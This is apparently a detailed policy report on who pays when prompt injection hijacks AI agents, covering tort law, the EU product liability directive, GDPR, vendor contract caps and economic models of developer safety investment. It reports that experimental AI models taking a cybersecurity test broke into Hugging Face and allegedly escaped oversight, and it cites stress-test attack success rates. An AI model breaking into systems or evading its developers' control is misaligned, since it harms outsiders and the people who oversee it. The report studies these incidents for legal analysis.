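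Suppose a free clinic runs one of the 100 agents. The agent is worth $60,000 a year to the clinic and another $70,000 to patients, who pay nothing. Its expected harm is $100,000, so society as a whole is $30,000 better off with it. Strict liability would stop the deployment unless somebody paid the $40,000 difference between the expected harm and the agent's value to the clinic, while negligence would allow it.

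LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in a commentary on a California AI bill that building AI should still be profitable under strict liability if its social value exceeds its social cost. This holds only if the developer can charge for enough of that value. Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit outsiders.

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not solve the problem, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model refused a useful but risky request. Only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would change the developer's decision about such requests. He doubts that a legislature would create one, or that anyone could easily administer it. His reply is a good one for medical advice, where the benefits are spread among millions of people.

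This argument is less persuasive for most business agents. When a company lets an agent read its email and search its customer records, most of the benefit is saved staff time, which the company keeps and the developer can charge for, but much of the harm from a leak falls on outsiders. For these uses, the harm that developers and their customers don't pay for is probably larger than the benefits the developer can't charge for, which favours strict liability. Strict liability would also give a developer reason to adopt a restrictive design if the harm it prevented outweighed the lost usefulness. For free public services, the benefits the developer can't charge for may be larger than the unpaid harm.

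A compromise would be to apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous AI. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues for strict liability because advanced AI creates risks to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully mitigate. Others would limit the rule to particular capabilities. Ramakrishnan argues that the ability to design new pathogens could plausibly count as abnormally dangerous, but the ability to send emails efficiently could not. Prompt injection does much of its damage through ordinary abilities like sending emails, so a rule limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities would miss most of that damage.

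Full liability can also be excessive when a provider sells the same AI service to productive users, attackers and defenders. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) describes a model of this case by the economist Joshua Gans. In the model, making the provider liable can exclude some productive users, and compensating the targets of attacks weakens their defences, which increases the attackers' profits. If access to cybersecurity is fixed and the provider is a monopoly whose service is worth supplying, Gans finds that partial liability can be justified but full liability never is.

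How compensation affects defences depends on who receives it. Compensating outsiders would hardly make them less careful, since they can do little to protect their data. But a deployer can restrict its agent's permissions, and might not bother if the developer covered all its losses.

### Reasons not to look for risks

Liability may also discourage companies from finding out how dangerous their products are. A developer that tests its model and discovers a serious weakness creates evidence that the model can cause harm and that the developer knew. That evidence may help victims win their lawsuits and may expose the developer to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this especially troubling for AI because so much of the expertise needed to understand the risks is inside the companies.

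*The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) describes a related problem. Courts often ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the harm. People are bad at predicting how AI systems will fail, so foreseeing a failure depends largely on the developer's own testing. A developer that does little testing can more easily argue that it could not have foreseen the failure.

Strict liability removes part of this problem, since victims can receive compensation without showing that the company knew of the risk. But it makes another part worse, because the company owes damages for every accident that victims can trace to its model and so gains more from making accidents hard to trace.

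Suppose all victims can prove their case if the developer keeps detailed records of what its model read and did, but only half can if it does not. Under strict liability, a careful developer owes $10m a year with the records and $5m without them, so it would give up as much as $5m a year to avoid keeping them. Under negligence, the same developer owes nothing either way, and the records may help it prove it was careful. A careless developer would want to avoid keeping records under either rule.

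Ramakrishnan gives a similar example about publishing a model for anyone to download. If a criminal then uses the model in a cyberattack, the victims will find it harder to show which model was used than if the developer had run it on its own servers and logged its use. Under negligence, a court might find this riskier form of release careless, which gives the developer a reason to avoid it that strict liability does not.

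*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. This is more plausible under negligence, where a company can use its records to show that it took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the same records would not reduce the compensation it owed, although they might help it avoid punitive damages.

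Fear of lawsuits has not stopped developers from discussing prompt injection publicly. OpenAI writes openly about the problem, and Anthropic published the stress test in which more than 90% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, a figure that a victim's lawyer could quote in court. One reason to publish such results is that customers want to compare models. It is unclear whether developers would stay as open if outsiders began to win large awards over hijacked agents.

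Ramakrishnan concludes that neither liability rule can solve this problem by itself. He wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate the risks of their models, and to give government officials or independent experts the power to check, before anyone is harmed, that they have.

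## Does the law make developers pay for a flaw nobody knows how to fix?

Mostly, it does not. In the United States, a developer will probably have to pay for harm caused by a hijacked agent only if it could reasonably have made the agent safer. A new European Union law, which applies from 9 December 2026, comes closer to strict liability but does not cover leaked data or lost money, two of the most obvious results of prompt injection.

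### American law and the safer alternative

State courts make most American accident law. They often follow the Restatements, non-binding summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. As Sharkey explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a product can be defective because it departs from its intended design, because the design itself is dangerous, or because the maker failed to warn of a risk. The case for strict liability is strongest when a product departs from its design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. But a hijacked agent usually works as its developer built it, and every copy of the model has the same weakness. A victim therefore has to show that the design or the warnings were defective.

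Under the 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a victim who blames a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the danger. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this demanding test in full. Most use some form of risk-utility test, in which the jury weighs the design's benefits against its risks.

A flaw that cannot be fixed can still count as a defect, because an alternative design only has to reduce the danger. In the July tests, attackers succeeded ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5. If real attacks followed the same pattern, about nine in ten of the hijackings that worked on Sol would have failed on Opus 5. That would comfortably meet the usual requirement to show that a better design would probably have prevented the harm. The victim would still need experts to show that OpenAI could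 have built an equally robust model at a reasonable cost, which may be difficult because Anthropic does not publish everything about how it trains its models.

Suing the developer of the most robust model would be harder. The victim might propose a restrictive design such as CapLite, which more than halves the number of tasks an agent completes. A jury could easily find that design unreasonable for a general office assistant, though perhaps not for an agent that only pays invoices. If the victim can't propose a better design, the developer pays nothing, and outsiders bear the remaining harm, as they do under negligence.

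In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's supreme court held that victims can also prove a design defective by showing that the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. If people ask an assistant for an out-of-office reply, most would expect it not to send their resignation, even if nobody knows how to build a better one. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited this test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. A judge could easily decide that how well a language model resists hidden text is too technical for the test.

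### Unavoidably unsafe products

Comment k to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a rule from 1965, seems to fit prompt injection almost exactly. It concerns products that are "quite incapable of being made safe for their intended and ordinary use". Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could have very serious side effects but protected people from a dreadful death. A company that prepares such a product properly and gives adequate warnings is not strictly liable for the harm the product causes.

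Developers would probably gain little from comment k. Courts have mostly applied it to prescription drugs and medical devices, and many apply it only if no safer design was available. When there was none, the victim would usually lose the risk-utility test anyway. Comment k would therefore matter mainly where a victim could otherwise win by relying on consumer expectations, and it does not excuse negligence.

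The comparison with vaccines also fails for people who don't use the agent themselves. A patient benefits from the vaccine and can discuss the risks with a doctor first. Someone whose records are in a supplier's database may get no benefit from the supplier's agent and never hear a warning about it.

### Warnings to deployers

Developers must also warn of dangers that are not obvious. OpenAI and others have publicly done so for prompt injection, so a deployer would struggle to argue that it wasn't warned. Under the 1998 Restatement, a company cannot rely on a warning when it could reasonably have made the design safer. But if no safer design exists, an adequate warning may be all the law requires, even though the warning protects outsiders only if the deployer acts on it.

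The duty can continue after a sale. Sharkey points out that a seller may have to warn customers when it learns, or should have learned, that a product poses a substantial risk. This could matter a great deal for AI models, because a developer can learn of a weakness after release even if the model hasn't changed, as Anthropic did when Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker beat Opus 5. A developer that kept such a result from its existing customers would be in a weaker position in court than Anthropic, which published it.

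Sharkey also thinks developers may have to warn about dangers that arise only when other companies build on their models. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that manufacturers could be liable for not warning about asbestos parts others had added to their equipment. But the court limited this duty to cases where the manufacturer had no reason to think users would realise the danger. Businesses that deploy agents have had plenty of public warnings about prompt injection, so the case may help victims less than Sharkey suggests.

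### Lost money and leaked data

Victims may recover nothing even if they prove a defect. American product liability mainly covers physical injury and damage to property other than the product itself, and courts often refuse claims for purely financial loss. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), hackers stole card details from a supermarket chain, and banks sued the chain for the cost of replacing cards and refunding customers. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, partly because the card networks' contracts already dealt with such losses.

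Other courts have been more generous to plaintiffs. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers stole the personal data of 62,000 current and former employees of a hospital group and used some of it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's supreme court allowed the employees to sue for their financial losses because the employer had collected the data and had a duty to take reasonable care of it. If an agent leaked such data, this reasoning would support a claim against the deployer that stored it, but it would not obviously support one against the model's developer.

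These limits can remove the developer's incentive. In the worked example, a developer that skips its $4m programme causes $20m of harm a year. If courts let victims recover only 15% of that, the developer would owe $3m in damages and save $1m by skipping the programme.

### What the new European directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies first sell or put into use after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive covers software explicitly. Its recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose) in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) count AI systems as products, even when customers use them over the internet, and the companies that provide them as manufacturers.

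The directive helps victims of a hijacked agent in several ways. A cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. A manufacturer owes a victim no less because a criminal exploited the vulnerability, and it cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract. If a deployer builds a defective model into its own product, the victim can claim the full amount from either the deployer or the developer. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the deployer's product, for instance because the deployer had removed a safeguard.

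But only people, not companies, can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm: death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work; and the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for work. The recitals say that financial loss and invasions of privacy do not create liability by themselves, and distinguish destroyed data from leaked data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any resulting losses. The directive would not help them recover that money from the agent's maker.

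| What the hijacked agent does | US product liability claim against the developer | Claim under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks a person's private records | Unlikely to succeed | No |
| Sends a person's money to a criminal | Unlikely to succeed | No |
| Deletes a person's family photographs | Uncertain, as courts disagree on whether data is property | Yes, if the product is defective |
| Deletes a company's records | Uncertain, for the same reason | No |
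| Causes a physical injury | Yes, if the design or warnings are defective | Yes, if the product is defective |

All the harm in the worked example comes from leaked data, so the developer would normally owe nothing under the directive. If 30% of the harm were instead of a kind the directive covers, and courts treated every hijacking as the result of a defect, the developer would owe damages of $6m a year without its programme and $3m with it. The programme would cost $4m and save only $3m, so the developer would not fund it.

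The directive does more to help victims prove their case. If a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product did not keep legally required logs. If the evidence is too technical, the victim may only need to show that a defect, or its connection to the harm, is likely. These rules give developers less reason to make accidents hard to trace, although a court cannot order a company to hand over records it never had.

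### Can a known flaw count as undiscoverable?

A manufacturer is not liable under the directive if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau, Hofmann and Pflücke, 2025) describes this defence as one of the pillars of product liability law.

Developers should not be able to use this defence for prompt injection. The defence depends on whether anyone could discover the defect, not on whether anyone could fix it, and developers have written about prompt injection for years. *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the 1985 directive, supports this reading. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but at first they had no test to show which. The High Court held that the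 defence did not apply once the risk was known, even though nobody could identify the infected bags.

A developer might argue that the defect was the particular trick, which nobody had seen before, rather than the general weakness. This would be more convincing if the attack worked in a completely new way than if it was another hidden instruction in an email. Discoveries made after release can also count against a developer, because the relevant knowledge is the most advanced available anywhere while the manufacturer controls the product, and a manufacturer that can still update its software remains in control. A developer that runs its model on its own servers would therefore have to keep up with new research on attacks.

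A better argument for developers is that the product is not defective at all. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a developer could say that nobody is entitled to expect the impossible. The judge in the blood case rejected a similar argument and held that it was irrelevant whether the producer could have avoided the risk. But another English judge disagreed in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant.

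The directive does not settle this. Under the recitals, warnings cannot make a defective product safe, so a developer cannot avoid liability just by telling customers that agents are easy to trick. Nor does the existence of a better product by itself make a worse one defective. If courts follow the blood case, developers will pay for covered harm even when they could not have prevented it. The directive will work much more like negligence if courts follow the hip case and nobody can build a safer product.

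### Data protection and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

Europeans whose personal data is leaked have a better claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It requires an organisation that decides how to use personal data to secure it appropriately, given the available technology and the cost. When a business gives an agent access to its customer records, that organisation is normally the deployer. If it breaks the rules, people can claim compensation for financial loss and distress.

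In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case against Bulgaria's tax agency, from which hackers had stolen data on millions of people. The court held that a successful attack does not prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its security was adequate. It also held that a well-founded fear that the data will be misused can justify compensation.

This gives the deployer a reason to take care. In the worked example, limiting an agent's permissions costs $20,000 a year. If the limits count as appropriate security and the developer has taken no precautions, a deployer that sets them would owe nothing, while one that doesn't could expect to pay up to $200,000 a year in compensation. But people whose records leak despite the limits would still bear the harm, and the developer would be affected only if deployers demanded safer models. Actual compensation may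 also be much lower than the harm. In 2024, Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 could be enough for a Facebook user who had lost control of personal data.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier for victims to prove that a company's fault had caused an AI system to do harm. They would still have had to show fault, so careful developers would not have had to pay for the remaining risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while the centre-right opposed more regulation.

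One of the Green members wants the new rules to also cover testing and development. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The product liability directive exempts a manufacturer that proves it never sold the product or put it into use, so it might not cover harm from such a test.

### How far the court cases have gone

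In one of the first important American rulings, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product where the complaint was about its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and also allowed a claim that Google had supplied a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

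In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide blame ChatGPT and are suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The case shows how a safeguard the developer already has can help a victim's claim. OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Victims of prompt injection can rarely point to such a simple fix.

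A California court is now handling *Raine* together with similar cases. In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen cases, that there could soon be 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

Two other disputes involve people who were not using the chatbot, which would also be true of most victims of a hijacked agent. The Daily Journal (2026) describes a California case about whether ChatGPT contributed to a man killing his mother. In Florida, a woman is suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That argument would be weaker for prompt injection, because OpenAI has said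 publicly that attackers will keep trying it and some will succeed.

On November 16, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from dangerous models during testing and missed signs that the models had escaped. The state is therefore accusing OpenAI of carelessness, not asking it to pay for a risk that remained despite reasonable care.

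The case would also do little to compensate victims. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the conduct, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, though a court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum.

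OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). American courts have long been wary of this kind of defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboat owners lost barges in a storm after failing to equip their tugs with working radios. They argued that few other owners supplied radios, but the court held them liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Radios were available and cheap, however, so the case would not help a victim who could not name a precaution that OpenAI should have taken.

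Deployers are less able to blame the technology. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800, including interest and fees. The ruling concerned the airline's own customer and a mistake the airline could have corrected, so it offers little guidance for cases where a hijacked agent harms an outsider.

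### New statutes and pending bills

California has written a similar principle into law. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred anyone sued over harm from an AI system they developed, modified or used from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care, that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else caused it.

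That last argument matters for prompt injection because the developer can always blame an attacker. In American courts, someone else's crime generally does not excuse a defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A developer that ignored known attacks could therefore still be liable. But AB 316 creates no new right to compensation, and it does not make a careful developer pay for attacks that succeed despite its precautions.

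Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges consider AI socially useful. He thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

Congress could change the rule but has not. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. A year later, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI.

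The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but Transformer reported in December that the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. If Congress passed it, courts might have to decide whether a hijacked agent's actions are "unintended", since the attacker intended them but the developer did not.

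## Do contracts and prices give the incentive back to the developer?

Standard contracts leave nearly all the loss from a hijacked agent with the deployer. Prices could still give the developer a reason to prevent that loss, because a deployer that expects to pay for accidents should pay more for a model that causes fewer of them. But deployers struggle to tell how much safer one model is than another, and they have little reason to pay to prevent harm they don't have to compensate.

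### What the standard terms provide

Most businesses use a model on the developer's published terms. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic supplies its models "as is" and does not promise that they are accurate or error-free. A customer can recover at most what it paid Anthropic in the previous 12 months. This cap applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract, even if Anthropic could have foreseen the loss. Anthropic also excludes indirect losses, including lost profits, business and data. A customer that pays $50,000 a year and has a $10m accident could therefore recover at most $50,000, and perhaps nothing.

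OpenAI's standard agreement from May 2025 was slightly more generous. OpenAI promised that its services would broadly match their documentation, and its 12-month cap did not cover wilful misconduct or gross negligence, which is carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, indicates in *OpenAI Business Terms* that OpenAI's January 2026 version kept the cap, and it quotes a clause with the same exceptions. The promise about documentation is of little use against prompt injection, because OpenAI tells customers that some attacks will succeed.

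These caps do not bind outsiders, who never agreed to them, so an outsider who can prove a case against the developer can still claim the full harm. But the developer may then be able to recover the money from the deployer through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers promised to cover damages from any outsider's claim related to an application they had built, and the cap did not limit this promise. If a court ordered OpenAI to pay $10m to people whose records an agent leaked, OpenAI could ask the deployer for the whole $10m, although the deployer could normally recover no more than its yearly fees from OpenAI.

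Anthropic asks businesses for a narrower indemnity, covering claims related to data the customer supplied or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules. But anything an agent reads reaches the model as the customer's input, so Anthropic could argue that the indemnity covers claims over a leak of the customer's database. The indemnity does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law, and lawyers could dispute whether negligence counts as a violation.

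Under Microsoft's *For Online Services*, customers are responsible for the design and use of any agent they build with Microsoft's AI services. If they use Microsoft's services where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, or cause physical or environmental damage, they must cover all resulting claims without limit, including claims that Microsoft itself was negligent. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* reports that in October 2026 Google extended its ban on high-risk uses to explicitly include AI agents. Such clauses encourage deployers to keep agents out of dangerous work, but they also give the developer less reason to make that work safer.

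Consumers have even less protection. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for every action Claude takes for them. Users also promise to cover Anthropic's losses from any claim related to their use of the service, a broader promise than businesses make. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for supervising its agents and for what the agents do, including any purchases. Consumer protection laws override some of these terms, and the EU's new product liability directive overrides them for the kinds of harm it covers.

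The lowest caps apply to trial versions, consumers and free services. They appear in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* and consumer terms, a Google Cloud clause quoted by ConductAtlas, and OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which cover shops that send OpenAI their product listings.

| Customer or service | Most the customer can recover |
|---|---|
| Businesses using Anthropic | Fees for the previous 12 months |
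| Businesses using OpenAI (2025 terms) | Fees for the previous 12 months, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully |
| Businesses using an Anthropic trial version | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less |
| Consumers using Anthropic | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more |
| Shops sending listings to OpenAI | $1,000 |
| Users of free Google Cloud services | $5,000 |

If a hijacked agent emptied the bank account of a consumer who pays Anthropic $20 a month, the consumer could recover at most $120. The low cap on trial versions matters because developers often release new kinds of agent as trials. Anthropic first released Claude's ability to operate a computer through the screen as a trial version, and attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 most often when it was doing this kind of work.

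Large customers can negotiate. Their contracts are rarely public, but big buyers of business software often obtain a higher liability cap for data breaches. The US government has its own version of Google's terms, which gives Google a right to "intervene" in lawsuits against an agency instead of taking over the defence. Google still disclaims every warranty not expressly stated in the contract.

Caps are also common among smaller vendors. TermScout, which rates contracts, reported in March 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 33% promised to cover customers against intellectual property claims.

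### Why developers cover copyright claims

The large developers do promise to protect customers against copyright claims. If a copyright owner sues over something the model wrote, the developer defends the customer and pays any damages. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that by the end of 2023 Anthropic had joined Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM, Adobe and Shutterstock in offering this protection, though generally not to people who used free versions. Anthropic's liability cap and the one in OpenAI's 2025 agreement do not apply to these claims. Google Cloud's indemnity covers claims over its training data and claims over what its models produce.

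Developers cannot guarantee that a model will never reproduce protected work, so in this case they have accepted a residual risk. They also make their customers take care. OpenAI will not pay if the customer switched off or ignored its safety features, or changed the output in a way that led to the claim. For customers who can adjust the safety settings themselves, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* makes the protection depend on putting specified safeguards in place.

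Covering hijacked agents the way developers cover copyright claims would be much riskier for them. A developer chooses its own training data and builds its own copyright filters, and copyright owners can already sue it directly over the same material. The harm from a hijacking depends mostly on what the deployer lets the agent read and do, and a new attack could affect thousands of deployers in the same week. These differences probably explain why developers cover copyright claims but not hijackings. But the copyright promise shows that a developer can accept liability for something it cannot fully prevent while requiring its customers to be careful.

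### What a safer model is worth to a deployer

In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain freely and at no cost, they will agree on the same efficient precautions no matter which of them is legally liable. Developers and deployers already have contracts with each other. A deployer that bears the loss should therefore be willing to pay the developer to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the loss.

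In the worked example, suppose that each of the 100 deployers pays the developer $50,000 a year. A deployer that has an accident owes outsiders the full $10m and can recover $50,000 of it from the developer. The deployers take no precautions, so two accidents happen in an average year. The developer's $4m programme would prevent one of them, but this would save the developer only $50,000 in capped payments, so it would not run the programme if it considered only its own costs.

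The deployers would save the other $9.95m, or $99,500 each. To break even, the developer would have to charge each of them an extra $39,500, raising the yearly bill from $50,000 to $89,500. Each deployer would still be $60,000 better off. If both sides know what the programme achieves, they should agree to it despite the cap.

The result depends on how much the deployers owe outsiders.

| Deployers' position | Saving to the developer | Saving to the deployers | Worth $4m in total? |
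|---|---|---|---|
| Take no care and owe the full harm | $50,000 | $9.95m | Yes |
| Limit their agents' permissions and owe the full harm | $25,000 | $4.975m | Yes |
| Take no care and owe 15% of the harm | $50,000 | $1.45m | No |
| Owe outsiders nothing | $0 | $0 | No |

Even when the law protects outsiders, a deployer may owe them nothing, for example under the GDPR if the limits it put on the agent count as appropriate security. The deployer would then have no reason to pay for a safer model to protect them, although it might still pay to avoid its own losses. A negligence rule for deployers can therefore remove the developer's incentive as well. A deployer without assets would also spend little to avoid damages it could never pay.

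A higher cap would give the developer a direct reason to run the programme, even without a price increase. If the deployers take no care, the programme prevents one accident a year, so it pays for itself once the cap is above $4m per accident, 80 times the yearly fee. If the deployers limit their agents' permissions, it prevents only half an accident a year, so the cap would have to be above $8m.

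### Can deployers tell which model is safer?

A deployer that cannot tell whether the developer has run the programme will not pay extra for it. A developer that runs it anyway has to charge the same price as one that doesn't, and loses almost $4m a year. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars. When buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, they offer an average price, and owners of good cars have less reason to sell.

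The programme is worth $99,500 a year to each deployer if it works, and the developer needs $39,500. A deployer that cares only about average losses would pay that price if it thought the programme had at least a 40% chance of working as claimed. But if every developer can make the same claim without running a programme, deployers should not rely on the claim alone.

A deployer would learn very little from experience. With a 2% chance of an accident each year, it would have one every 50 years on average, and with a 1% chance, one every 100 years. Even if all 100 deployers shared their records, they would be comparing an average of two accidents a year with one. They would need many years to be sure that the difference was not luck, and by then the developer would have replaced the model.

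Published tests are more useful, especially when an outside firm such as Gray Swan runs the same attacks on several companies' models. These tests can show large differences, such as the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna in July. But the developer often decides what to publish, and a deployer also needs to know how the model will perform in its own product. A good score can also quickly become outdated, as Opus 5's did when Gray Swan improved its automated attacker.

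A deployer could test the models itself, but if a reliable test cost $70,000 a year, it would spend more than the $60,000 it stands to gain. The 100 deployers could share a $1m test for $10,000 each, but each would prefer to let the others pay and then read the results.

A developer could also show that its model is safe by promising to pay for accidents. Covering all the harm would cost it an average of $14m a year with the programme ($10m in compensation and $4m for the programme itself) and $20m without it. A developer that offered full cover for an extra $15m a year in fees would therefore make money only if it ran the programme, so deployers could infer from the offer that it did, without testing the model.

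The existing caps prevent this. When the developer pays at most $50,000 per accident, its promise costs only $50,000 a year more without the programme than with it, so the promise reveals almost nothing. But full cover would remove the deployers' own reason to be careful, so the developer would have to limit their agents' permissions in the contract and check that deployers kept to those limits.

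### Bargaining after the developer has invested

Even if deployers can see exactly how safe a model is, the developer may not collect enough of what the improvement is worth to them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one developer that supplies several competing deployers. They act in the following order:

1. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety.
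2. Each deployer separately negotiates a fee with the developer.
3. Each deployer chooses how much safety work of its own to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

In the basic version, only deployers pay for accidents, through fines or damage to their reputations. Before the developer's fee, each unit that a deployer produces costs it

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the developer's investment in safety and k is the deployer's, both measured by the amount of training data. A model with no extra safety training has n = 1. The term a covers ordinary production costs and the cost of accidents that training can't prevent. The term b is the accident cost that training can reduce, and β determines how quickly it falls. ρ is between 0 and 1, because the developer's general data is less useful for a deployer's particular task than data the deployer collects itself.

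Each deployer trains the model only up to the level of safety beyond which more training would cost the deployer more than it saves. If the developer does more safety training, the deployer does correspondingly less. As long as the deployers still do some safety training, a larger investment by the developer saves them money but doesn't make the finished product safer.

For prompt injection, the developer's own choice usually matters more, because most deployers rely on the developer to train the model to resist attacks.

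The developer may invest too little because it has already spent the money when negotiations begin, which economists call a hold-up problem. In Tsoy's model, each side's share of the gain from using the AI model depends on its bargaining power, so the developer pays the whole cost of an improvement but receives only part of the benefit.

In the worked example, leaving aside the small capped payments, the programme is worth $10m a year to deployers that take no care and are liable for the full harm. If the developer can obtain half of that gain through a flat fee, it receives $5m and runs the $4m programme. If it can obtain only 30%, it receives $3m and does not run the programme, because it needs at least 40% to cover the cost. If deployers have already limited their agents' permissions, the programme is worth only $5m to them, and the developer needs at least 80%.

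The deployers would all be better off if they could agree in advance to pay for the programme. But each negotiates separately and gets the safer model whether or not it helps pay.

Tsoy's formulas suggest the effect can be large. Suppose the developer charges a flat subscription and has half the bargaining power, ρ is one half, and the deployers still do some safety training themselves. The developer then invests only a quarter of what would maximise the combined profits of the developer and its deployers. In this case, the finished product is no less safe, because the deployers make up the difference, but each deployer pays separately for work the developer could have done once for all of them.

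Charging per token, as developers usually do for businesses that build on their models, weakens the incentive further. The charge raises the deployer's cost of each sale, so the deployer sells less and loses some customers to rivals. Each dollar the developer collects therefore costs the deployer more than a dollar in profit. A flat subscription avoids this, and Tsoy finds that it leads the developer to invest more in safety.

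Competition between deployers has the opposite effect. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Deployers therefore tend to value safety more than a single company would, and the developer receives part of this value through its fees. The developer may even invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. But when deployers do no safety training and pay per token, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer invests less than would be best for the industry and its customers together, even ignoring harm to outsiders.

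### Splitting liability or adding to it

Tsoy also considers making the developer liable by law. The result depends on whether this shifts some of the deployers' existing liability to the developer or creates new liability for harm that nobody paid for before.

If the developer takes over part of the deployers' liability, it raises its fees by the same amount. Profits and investment in safety stay the same. If this is right, the caps and indemnities in current contracts mostly affect fees, and developers lack the incentive to invest in safety because outsiders often cannot make anyone pay.

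New legal liability can raise or lower safety investment. The direction depends on the accident cost that training can reduce, multiplied by the margin on each unit before that cost is subtracted. This margin is the highest price anyone would pay minus the other costs of making the unit, including the cost of accidents that training cannot prevent.

Suppose the highest price is $100 and these other costs are $50, which leaves a margin of $50. Without extra safety training, avoidable accidents cost $2 per unit.

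| Change in the law | Margin | Avoidable accident cost | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $50 | $2.00 | 100 |
| Developer takes over half of the existing liability | $50 | $2.00 | 100 |
| New liability of $1, all avoidable | $50 | $3.00 | 150 |
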